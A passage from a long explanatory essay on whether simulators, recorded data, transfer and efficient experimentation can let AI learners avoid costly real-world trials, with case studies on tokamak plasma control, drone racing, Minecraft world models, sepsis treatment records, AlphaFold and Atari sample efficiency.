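Dann and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two players. One player adjusts the simulator, while the other searches for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score. They prove that the second player's search is an ordinary learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error. In experiments on simple control tasks, the method reduced the simulator's errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the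 best possible performance. The method still needs real data on how the policy behaves, but it shows which measurements are worth making.

### A fusion reactor and a drone race

Two well-known projects show that these methods can work on real machines. The first involved a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma (a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms) in the hope of producing energy by fusion. The plasma is unstable, so the voltages on the magnetic coils have to change thousands of times a second. Engineers usually design separate controllers for each plasma shape, which works but takes a lot of effort.

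Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a single neural network to control all 19 coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. They ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, usually for one to three days, and then connected the network to the real machine without further training. In a test that took the plasma through a series of changes, the network kept the electric current within about 0.6 kiloamperes of its target and the edge of the plasma within about 0.8 centimetres, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. It also held two separate plasmas in the machine at once throughout a 200-millisecond test.

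The learner made no trial-and-error attempts on the real tokamak, but earlier experiments there supplied the starting states, the noise and delay of the sensors, and realistic ranges for three properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance. Each simulated run used different values from these ranges. The network was not given these values, so it had to cope with the full ranges. The team also penalised the network or ended the run when it entered conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, which stopped the network from exploiting those errors.

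The simulation gap did little damage partly because the controller measured the real plasma 10,000 times a second, so the network could respond quickly when the plasma drifted from the simulator's prediction. The learner also had a short horizon. Its discount was 0.99, as in the worked example above, so the 100 steps that mattered most covered a hundredth of a second. Degrave and colleagues nevertheless warn that a more powerful network with a memory might specialise too much in the simulator and do worse on the real machine.

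The result is better evidence that practice in a simulator can replace practice on a machine than that simulator practice leads to superhuman performance. The team thinks existing methods could probably have controlled the two plasmas too, with much more work.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that steers itself with an onboard camera and motion sensors (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). It raced three human champions, who steered by remote control and had a week to practise on the seven-gate course. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. A drone exactly as good as the champions would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the results show that Swift had reached their level but not that it was clearly better.

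Swift first practised for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew the drone around the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, and compared the flights with the simulator's predictions. They used the differences to add two corrections to the simulator, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and one for forces missing from the simulator. Swift completed its training with another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Repeating the correction brought almost no further improvement.

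The corrections made a large difference. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other methods in computer tests. All four finished the course in an idealised simulator, and the fastest was a method that followed a path calculated in advance. When the team added realistic sensor errors or air forces, none of the other three finished a lap, including one that had practised with randomised conditions. So randomising a simulator isn't always enough, and here less than a minute of the right data helped more.

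Swift needed more real data than those fifty seconds, though. The team had already measured the air forces on the drone in real flights and used flight logs to model the battery and motors. They could collect this data because a failed flight destroys at most a drone. The course was also always the same, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that Swift could fail if the lighting changed, which would hardly affect a human pilot.

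### What later work has added

Swift raced on its own team's course. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology that had also learned in simulation beat human champions in Abu Dhabi, in a competition the university did not organise. This partly eases the concern that such results depend on racing on the developers' own course.

In fusion, training now takes less computing power and has spread to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for a larger tokamak in San Diego. It trained in less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads, while the TCV team had used 5,000 simulators at once. The training varied the plasma's starting shape and the coil currents, among other things, and the controller was less precise in conditions outside that range. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion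 Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar projects for tokamaks in China and South Korea, at least one of which used a simulator calibrated with experiments. In England, *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on the MAST Upgrade tokamak, with neural networks replacing a slower physics calculation.

A study of plasma shutdown bears more directly on dangerous trials. At the end of each run, operators have to bring down the plasma's current without losing control of it, because a sudden collapse can damage a large machine. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from the TCV machine. They searched in the model for a safe shutdown plan, predicted the outcome and only then ran the plan on TCV. After each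 day of experiments they retrained the model on the new results, and the shutdowns became faster and less likely to end in a collapse.

After a few trial runs, five demanding runs in a row ended safely. The team then raised the current by about 20%, from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, in a kind of run for which TCV had no shutdown records. Wang and colleagues advise caution because they had so few runs. Five successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Still, the approach suits new reactors such as ITER, an international project in France, whose operators will start with no records of their own and will raise the power in small steps.

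Engineering design has fewer clear cases, and the best ones come from computing. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a program that uses language models to rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best, had found a better way to assign jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. It searched in a simulator that Google had built from records of past workloads. Measurements in the real data centres then confirmed the gain, about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A data centre is almost ideal to simulate, because Google designed the machines itself and records nearly everything they do. A rocket engine is much harder to simulate. None of these projects had to foresee a new way for a complicated machine to break, which matters for Lee's argument.

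### Cells without equations

Physicists could write down most of the rules for plasma control in advance, such as how a plasma's shape depends on the balance between magnetic force and pressure. The drone's designers likewise started from the equations of flight. Transformer contrasts meteorologists, who can describe the atmosphere with equations, with biologists, who can't even list everything the body contains, let alone say what all of it does. AlphaFold learned protein shapes from the many shapes that biologists had already measured, so it did not solve this problem. A breast tumour also sends signals to other organs before any of its cells spread, so a simulator of the tumour alone would miss part of the disease.

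Biologists have therefore tried to learn the rules from data. A "virtual cell" model is a neural network that predicts how active each of a cell's genes will be after a drug enters the cell or somebody switches off one of its genes. An accurate model would let a learner test millions of drugs on simulated cells.

In August 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders reported in *Nature Methods* that seven deep-learning models predicted the effects of altering one or two genes no better than very simple methods did. For two genes, one simple method added together the effects of altering each gene separately.

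Tests in 2026 give a more mixed picture. *VCBench* (2026), a set of tests for virtual cell models, summarises recent evidence that simple linear models and plain averages can still match or beat complex networks in some settings, although measures that focus on the effects specific to each drug or gene sometimes favour deep learning. The new model in *PerturbDiff* (2026) has an average error equal to or lower than that of strong rivals across three datasets, but a linear method remains competitive on that measure, especially where the data vary less. *MRFlow* (2026), from October, still compares its new model with the average untreated cell, the average of the training data and a simple regression, to guard against a model that beats only weak competitors.

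Averages do so well because most genes hardly respond. If a drug changes the activity of 100 genes out of 20,000, a prediction that nothing changes is right for 99.5% of genes but wrong for the 100 that researchers want to know about. *VCBench* describes the same problem with linear models, which can agree well with the data overall and still make large errors about which genes a drug affects.

This matters more for a search-based learner than for most users, because the learner has to compare drugs. If a model predicts the average response for every new drug, its typical error may be small, but every drug gets the same score, so the search cannot tell which are better. A somewhat better model can mislead the search, because its scores differ partly through real effects and partly through its own errors. A search through a million drugs will find many that score well because of those errors.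 A laboratory can catch these by testing the top hundred candidates on real cells, so such a model might still save a great deal of work, though it would not replace the laboratory.

*VCBench* also notes that the same drug can have different effects in different cell types, and that results vary between laboratories with different procedures. Both make it hard to use a model beyond its training data. Even a perfect virtual cell would not capture how a patient's organs affect one another or how diseases develop over years.

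### When a simulator can replace trials

A simulator can replace most real trials if people already know the rules that decide the outcome and a computer can apply them fast enough. A modest set of real measurements can then settle the limited number of unknown quantities, such as the resistance of a plasma or the drag on a drone. If the rules are unknown, the learner has to infer them from data too, and can collect that data only as fast as real experiments run. Plasma control meets both conditions, but most of medicine doesn't. Rockets fall in between, since engineers can calculate the air flow around the vehicle much better than they can predict a mistake in its assembly.

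The errors also have to stay small over the period the learner plans for. Frequent measurements help a lot, because they let a controller correct its course before the errors build up. A doctor who sees a patient every three months has fewer chances to make corrections than a controller that reads its sensors 10,000 times a second, and an engineer may have none once a rocket has launched with a faulty valve.

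The learner must also stay within the range where the simulator is accurate, which limits how novel its solutions can be. The two plasmas in TCV were an unusual arrangement, but they obeyed the same equations as a single plasma, so the simulator still applied. There may be no such equations for a drug that acts on the body in a completely new way. A learner can go beyond the data in small steps, as Wang and colleagues did with a 20% increase in current, but only if it tests each step in a real trial whose failure would be tolerable.

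Finally, somebody has to check the result in reality. For Swift, that meant another flight around the course, and for a controller on an existing tokamak it means another short run. For a drug that cuts the yearly death rate from 10% to 9%, it means the trial with 27,000 patients. A simulator could help researchers choose a better drug for that trial. Before it could replace the trial, it would have to correctly predict the results of many others, including trials of drugs unlike any it had learned from.

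## Learning from records instead of new trials

People in medicine, engineering and finance have already run and recorded a great many trials. Offline learning trains a program only on such records, so nobody gets hurt during training. If the records contain enough information, premise 3 is false, because the program can get from them what AlphaZero had to get from its own games.

A program trained on doctors' decisions can treat patients better than the doctors do if it also learns from how their patients fared. If it only copies the decisions, it can do only about as well as the doctors.

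### Better than the people who kept the records

Suppose two patients arrive at a hospital with the same infection. One gets a strong drug and is stable after 2 days, then rests in bed and recovers after another 10, for a total of 12. The other gets a weaker drug and is stable after 6 days, then exercises and recovers after another 4, for a total of 10. A program that copies the better record gets its patients home in 10 days, but one that compares the records step by step can identify that both patients reached the same condition and that exercise then led to faster recovery. It will prescribe the strong drug followed by exercise, which takes 6 days and is a combination neither patient received.

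With longer records, the program works backwards from recovery. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the number of days that treatment *a* takes to bring a patient from condition *s* to the next condition, *s*′. The total time to recovery, if every later choice is the best one in the records, is

$$D(s,a) = d(s,a) + \min_{a'} D(s',a')$$

For a stable patient, *D* is 10 with rest and 4 with exercise, so the minimum is 4. For a new patient, *D* is 2 + 4 = 6 with the strong drug and 6 + 4 = 10 with the weak one. With real patients, each *d* is an average over many people. Kosoy's learner similarly improved on its advisor by combining steps the advisor sometimes took, but it had to act to learn, while this program finds the better plan before it treats anyone.

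Records also let a program cancel out individual mistakes. Suppose 101 doctors choose between the same two drugs, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A program that follows the majority will pick the better drug about 98% of the time, without any data on how patients did. But if the doctors all learned the same mistake from a textbook, the majority will be wrong too, and the program will need patient outcomes to detect the error.

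Joining records works only if "stable" means the same thing for both patients. Unlike identical chess positions, two patients recorded as stable may differ in ways the records don't show. If the strong drug causes kidney damage that nobody tests for, and exercise is dangerous for people with damaged kidneys, the six-day plan could kill the patient.

### Coverage and pessimism

How much a program can learn this way depends on coverage, the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions it needs to judge. Joining steps from different records makes this requirement easier to meet. If doctors choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours for three days, there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences, and no archive will contain more than a tiny fraction of them. But a program that sorts patients into 1,000 conditions has to judge only 25 options in each, or 25,000 pairs of condition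 and dose combination, and a large archive may well contain most of the pairs that matter.

Records contain no direct evidence about a dose that nobody gave. A program can estimate its effect by extrapolating from similar doses, but the estimate may be far too high. A learner that can run trials soon corrects this error by trying the dose and getting a worse result than predicted. An offline learner can't make that correction, and because it searches for the highest estimate, it tends to end up at the options it overrates most, as it does in an inaccurate simulator.

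The standard remedy is pessimism, which also guards against a simulator that may be wrong. The learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer records. Suppose doctors gave out three drugs at random for the same illness. If the penalty for a drug given to *n* patients is about 155/√*n* percentage points, the chance that any of the three estimates is off by more than its penalty is at most 5%.

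| Drug | Patients in the records | Recovered | Penalty (points) | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 70% | 1.5 | 68.5 |
| B | 800 | 75% | 5.5 | 69.5 |
| C | 4 | 100% | 77 | 23 |

The pessimistic learner chooses B. A learner without the penalty would choose C, even though a drug no better than A would cure four out of four patients about 24% of the time.

A short proof shows what pessimism guarantees. Write *r*ₐ for a drug's true recovery rate, *r̂*ₐ for its rate in the records and *b*ₐ for its penalty, and assume that no estimate misses by more than its penalty. If *â* is the drug with the highest score, then for any drug *a* in the records

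$$r_{\hat a} \;\ge\; \hat r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a} \;\ge\; \hat r_a - b_a \;\ge\; r_a - 2b_a$$

The outer steps hold because each estimate is off by at most its penalty, and the middle step holds because *â* has the highest score. So the learner's choice is never worse than drug *a* by more than twice *a*'s penalty. If A is the best drug, the learner loses at most about 3 points by choosing B. The other drugs' penalties don't appear in the result, so the records need to cover only the good options. Theorists have proved similar results for sequences of decisions, where the penalties add up over the situations that a good policy would lead to.

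Pessimism can also make the learner miss better treatments. If only 400 patients had taken B, its score would be 67.3 and the learner would stay with A, even though B is probably better. And if C is extremely effective, the guarantee is useless, because twice C's penalty is more than 100 points. A pessimistic learner is good at finding the best of what people have done often, but it will avoid almost anything they have rarely tried.

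### Diamonds from recorded play

The video game Minecraft is a good test of offline learning on a long task. A player starts with nothing and has to cut wood, make tools of wood, stone and iron, and dig deep underground to find a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the first program to find diamonds after learning from recorded play alone. Earlier programs had found them by practising in the game, which the Google DeepMind team ruled out because a half-trained robot can't safely practise in the real world.

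The records were 2,541 hours of play by contractors, with video of the screen, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as finding an item. Dreamer 4 first uses them to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the player will see next. One part compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers. Another predicts the next frame from the recent frames and the player's next action. During training, the team adds noise to recorded frames and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a plausible new frame in four steps.

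The result is a simulator that nobody programmed by hand. In one test, a human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier world model tested.

Next, the program learns to predict which action a contractor would take for a given task and whether the task has succeeded. This gives it a policy that copies the contractors and a way of scoring its own play. Then it practises inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a recorded moment and continues with imagined frames, and the program sorts its actions by whether things went better or worse than it expected. With the team's settings, training minimises

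$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{worse}}{\operatorname{avg}}\,\ln \pi(a) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{better}}{\operatorname{avg}}\,\ln \pi(a) \;+\; 0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the program gives to an action it took. The first two terms make the worse actions rarer and the better ones more common. The last term measures how far the program has moved from π_prior, the policy that copies the contractors. This distance is 0.69 if the program always takes an action that the copying policy would take half the time, and 4.6 if the copying policy would take it one time in a hundred. The term has much the same effect as pessimism, because it keeps the program close to play that the records cover.

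In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%.

OpenAI's earlier program, VPT, had the same contractor recordings. OpenAI used them to train a network that infers a player's actions from video, then used that network to label 270,000 hours of gameplay from the web. The version of VPT that learned only by copying these videos got as far as making sticks, in 53% of games. VPT later reached diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of practice in the game. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of the offline data and no practice in the game.

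Some of Dreamer 4's lead over VPT comes from better imitation, since Hafner and colleagues found that a modern imitation program trained only on the contractors' recordings also did better than VPT. But practice in the world model improved on imitation, especially for the items that are hardest to get, so Dreamer 4 learned something that imitation hadn't taught it.

Dreamer 4 still played far worse than a good player, so it is evidence that offline learning can outperform imitation, but not that it can outperform people. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, while a person needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, points out that, in general, imagined experience adds the model's own prediction errors to the limits of the data.

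*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mirror, a program built at MIT, has since done better, getting diamonds in 5.5% of games after training on recordings alone. Mirror uses a large video model trained first on web video and then on Minecraft footage. The model predicts what the screen would look like if the game went well, and a separate network works out which keys would produce that picture. The 5.5% also comes from seven successes, in 128 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even 2% is well above Dreamer 4's figure, though Mirror had the advantage of web video.

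Ryu and colleagues also cite a tougher human benchmark, in which people who had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of games. Mirror had an hour, so it remains some way behind. The team partly blames the contractors' recordings, which contain only a few hours of play for each of the later stages.

### Doctors' records

A program that learns from Minecraft recordings sees the same screen the contractor saw. Hospital records are less complete, because a doctor also sees the patient's colour, hears the breathing and talks to the family, and most of this is never written down.

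The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician learned a policy for both doses from intensive-care records, working backwards from survival or death much as in the infection example. The team could not let it treat patients, so they compared its recommendations with the doses doctors had given in a separate set of records. Patients whose doses matched its recommendations were the least likely to die.

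The critics' main objection was that doctors treat sicker patients differently. When a patient is doing fairly well, the doctor gives ordinary doses, and a program that has learned from thousands of similar patients will probably recommend ordinary doses too. When a patient is dying, the doctor may try something extreme. Patients whose doctors agreed with the program could then survive more often simply because they were less sick, which statisticians call confounding. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes confounding as the core problem of the field because patient records include only some of the reasons for a treatment.

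Hospital records can make a treatment look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to get it. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used records from a Boston hospital to compare patients who got only norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, with patients who also got a second drug, vasopressin. In the raw figures, 38.1% of the first group died and 53.8% of the second. But the patients who got vasopressin were already on more than twice the dose of norepinephrine, a sign that they were sicker. Adjusting for 24 recorded characteristics shrank the gap from almost 16 percentage points to 1.6, with a margin of error that easily included zero. A program that learned only from the raw figures would have concluded that adding vasopressin greatly raised the risk of death.

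Adjustment can correct only for factors that were recorded. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that learned treatment policies assume there are no unrecorded reasons behind doctors' choices, "which is rarely true". Neither pessimism nor more records of the same kind fixes this. The penalty in the table of drugs accounts for chance error and shrinks as records accumulate, but the error from confounding does not shrink. A program with a million records can therefore be very confident and wrong.

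Checking a learned policy against old records is also difficult. The direct method is to find patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done, and weight them to represent the rest. If doctor and policy agree half the time, and three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, about one patient in 262,000 would have received the policy's treatment throughout. An archive of 20,000 patients would probably contain none. Other methods use a model to estimate how patients would have responded, which brings back the risk that the model is wrong.

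The obvious solution is to test learned policies in proper trials, but few have been tested this way. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists learned policies for sepsis, sedation and blood pressure, and marks many of them "Retrospective evaluation only". *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of intensive care, likewise finds that most AI models for these wards are still in development or validation.

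OVISS, the nearest thing to a successor of the AI Clinician, derived a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients. Patients whose doctors had followed the rule died less often. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors who read AI studies, finds the benefit suspiciously large. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the estimated risk of death was 0.95 times the usual risk (range 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may have no benefit. A good timing rule might do better than the drug does on average, and the guide mentions some older evidence that timing matters. If the ratio is 0.95 and 40% of patients die without the drug, a trial would need about 9,300 patients per arm to detect the benefit.

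The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a test of the timing question. Hospitals start vasopressin either early, when the patient is on a low dose of the other drugs, or later, when that dose is four times as high. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, it can show whether starting earlier is better, but not whether a program can choose when to start for each patient.

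The newest evidence on AI advice at the bedside is mixed. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system's recommendations with doctors' actual decisions for 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. The physicians' judgment therefore still helped considerably in the cases where a superhuman adviser would be most useful.

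Clinicians would find it hard to use advice from a system that was better than they are. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated ward, points out that a program can improve on current practice only by recommending something the clinicians would not have done, and that harmful advice looks the same. A doctor who overrules every unfamiliar recommendation will reject the program's discoveries along with its mistakes.

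Learned policies do get proper trials where mistakes do little harm. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) tested one in a large randomised trial, described in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. The worst such an assistant normally does is send an unwelcome message, so it can try things out on people as AlphaZero tried out moves. Even here, Zhao warns that programs often learn from a surrogate, such as whether someone goes for a walk today, and improving that may not improve health in the long run.

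### The archive behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, is the strongest example of a program that went far beyond individual experts by learning from records. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. Transformer's reporter recalls a friend, a structural biologist, wondering whether everything he had been working on was now done.

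AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. A doctoral student can spend years preparing a handful of proteins for imaging under a microscope. If each structure took one person a year, an archive of 100,000 structures would represent 100,000 years of work. The experiments were slow and expensive, consistent with premise 2, but they had already been done when DeepMind began training AlphaFold.

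The archive was also unusually easy to learn from. Its entries are clean and follow one standard format, the right answer is always a shape, and biologists had ways to check any prediction. It is also largely free of confounding, because a biologist's choice of which protein to image does not change the protein's shape. Medical records are harder to learn from in this respect because a doctor's choice of drug depends on how ill the patient is.

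Most diseases have no such archive. Cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and a treatment might be a small molecule, a vaccine or a living cell therapy, so a program has no single kind of output to learn. The most important data, on how a tumour develops inside a person and what stops it, have to come from people who fall ill and are treated over years. Transformer also quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says his field has piles of data that nobody knows how to clean up, or even whether anyone can. Researchers recorded much of it for their own use, in notebooks and obsolete programs, and left out variables that later turned out to matter.

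More archives may be built. Jory Bell, a biotechnology investor, told Transformer that he now prefers companies with a new way to produce data in areas that have none. This makes sense for molecules and cells, but those problems are the furthest from the diseases people die of. A few illnesses, such as sickle cell anaemia, are caused by one faulty molecule, but heart disease and Alzheimer's are not, and an archive of how they progress would grow only as fast as people age.

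### From cheap fields to costly ones

If a field has too few records, a learner might use skills it learned in a field that has plenty. Cotra asked Narayanan about this kind of transfer, and he agreed it would count against his speed limit.

The two programs that found diamonds offer some support for Cotra. Video of people playing is plentiful, but video with a record of every key press is scarce. Dreamer 4's developers trained a world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the key presses for only 100 of them. It predicted the effects of actions almost as well as a model given every key press, with 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. When the key presses came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted what the same keys do in two stranger worlds, with 76% and 80% of the full benefit. Its predictions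 there were poor if it had not seen video of those worlds.

When Ryu and colleagues gave Mirror no key presses at all, it learned the controls by trying to reproduce what its video model imagined. After about 140 hours in the game, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games. Dreamer 3, an earlier program, did so in 1.7% after the same amount of practice, even though it had explicit rewards and simpler controls. Mirror's games were longer in this comparison, but the team reports that it also led by a large margin under equal conditions. A large stock of video thus replaced much of the practice in the game.

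Language models supply another kind of transfer, using skills learned from text and code to act with fewer trials. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave the source code of various games and control tasks to OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant running on the GPT-6 Astra model. Codex studied the rules and wrote a program for each one. These programs matched or beat ordinary trial-and-error learners while using far less experience, and for some tasks Codex needed no practice.

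But Codex could read the rules of its tasks, as AlphaZero could, and a patient has no source code to read. In the researchers' own comparison, access to the code helped. The tasks are also public benchmarks that researchers have used for years, so a language model's training text may have included descriptions of them, or even solutions. Cotra raised this difficulty herself. Testing for transfer requires knowing what a system has already seen, and AI companies don't disclose that. The forecasting contests of 2026 provide better evidence, because language models caught up with professional forecasters on events that had not yet happened. However, no forecaster there had to choose an action and bear the consequences.

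Cotra also proposed a test that wouldn't depend on the training data: whether a small team could build an agent that shopped or planned a wedding reliably, but only by checking everything three times, which made it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that this would be "super convincing", since he expects costs to fall quickly. As of 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable enough.

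Dreamer 4, Mirror and Codex all transferred skill between fields where trials are easy to run, so their developers could measure the results precisely. Dreamer 4's developers counted diamonds in 1,000 games. Testing whether a model trained on games and code chooses sepsis doses better than doctors do would require letting it set real doses for thousands of patients.

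## Getting more from each experiment

Simulators and old records reduce the number of real trials a learner needs, but it still needs new ones whenever it leaves the range they cover. The remaining reply to premise 3 is that a good learner could manage with very few. AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess don't refute this, because they were a way of calculating, and AlphaZero did not need them as evidence. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power could find it without playing any games. In medicine nobody knows all the rules, and a trial supplies information that no calculation can. The minimum number of trials therefore depends on how much information the learner lacks and how much each trial provides.

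### The fewest tests that could work

Suppose a chemist has a million compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium, but has no idea which. Testing them one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. It is much quicker to mix half of the compounds in one dish. If the bacteria die, the right compound is in that half, and if they survive, it is in the other half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so after 19 tests about two are left, and the twentieth decides between them. (Real compounds would react with one another or become too dilute, so chemists can only mix small groups.)

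No strategy can reliably identify the right compound among a million with fewer than twenty yes-or-no results. Twenty results can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different ways, enough to give every compound its own pattern. Nineteen can come out in only 524,288 ways, so the chemist would name the wrong compound in at least 475,712 of the million possible cases.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Picking one of *N* equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ *N* bits, which is 19.93 for a million. If each test gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, it supplies less than one bit, and the number of tests needed to be almost sure of the answer is at least about

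$$n = \frac{\log_2 N}{1 - H(e)}, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Here *H*(*e*) is the uncertainty that the errors leave. If the tests are wrong 10% of the time, it is 0.469, so each test supplies at most 0.531 bits and the chemist needs about 38 tests instead of 20. If they are wrong 40% of the time, the chemist needs nearly 700.

Clinical trials can supply far less than that. Suppose the researchers in the drug trial with death rates of 10% and 9% already know that the old drug's rate is 10%, and think the new drug's rate is equally likely to be 10% or 9%. Learning whether one patient on the new drug died gives them about 0.0002 bits. They would need at least 4,800 patients to settle which rate is right, however they analysed the results.

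Intelligence can therefore bring the number of tests down towards this floor but not below it. The floor is lower when the learner knows more at the start or measures more in each test. If experience with similar compounds makes it 50% likely that the right one is on a shortlist of 1,000, the chemist needs about 16 bits on average instead of 20. A measurement with more than two possible results can also supply more than one bit. An instrument that distinguishes 1,000 equally likely levels supplies almost 10 bits per reading, so two readings could in principle pick out one hypothesis in a million.

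### How far above the floor people are

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very wastefully. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a grid of about four million bits, and another grid arrives every ten years. Scientists study each grid between arrivals, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see, because they have worked out much of the physics of the universe the message shows.

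Yudkowsky thinks a fast enough machine could learn much more from ordinary data. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that some minimum amount of data is necessary, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks even Einstein used far more than that minimum.

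A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the possible explanations of a falling apple aren't given in a list, as the chemist's million compounds are. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. A learner that prefers simple explanations would rank that explanation low.

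More video wouldn't help much either, because once twenty frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, later frames add almost nothing. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with 160-kilogram balls and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal expects that an AI would work out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but only if it had the same experiments.

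The two claims are compatible up to a point. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be on the list, and titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that the machine would think it likely. A webcam frame can hold millions of bits, but only those that help tell hypotheses apart count toward the floor, and in a video of an apple almost none separate Newton's theory from Einstein's. So people may well be far above the floor, but a better reasoner would still have to set up a situation where the rival hypotheses predict different results. It also needs the true explanation on its list, or it can halve the list twenty times and still end up with a wrong answer.

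### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have mostly used video games to measure how far programs can cut the number of trials. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari 2600 games. That is 111 minutes of play per game, about as long as the professional game tester who set the human scores had to practise. Scores are usually scaled so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches the tester.

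For comparison, DeepMind's program DQN, published in 2015, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or almost 39 days of continuous play, and reached an average score of 220% and a median of 96%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached an average of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% with one five-hundredth of the data. The median is a better measure of general ability, because very high scores in a few games raise the average. EfficientZero scored 109% or less in half of the games.

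EfficientZero searches ahead as AlphaZero does, but nobody gives it the rules. It compresses each screen into a list of numbers, learns to predict how the list will change after each action, and searches among these predictions. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero, the DeepMind program on which they built it:

- After each action, the program compares its predicted list with the one it computes from the real next screen. Each comparison involves at least a few hundred numbers, while the game's score is only one.
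- The program predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In the tennis-like game *Pong*, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame.
- Old records show what followed from moves that the improved program would no longer make. The program replaces the later part of such a record with its model's estimate of how it would play now.

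All three get more out of each action. Comparing lists does this most directly, because it uses information already on the screen that earlier programs mostly ignored.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result without a model of the game. The program, BBF, learns only how much reward to expect from each action. Its average score passed the human level when the best and worst quarters of its results were left out, but it did not beat the human tester at every game.

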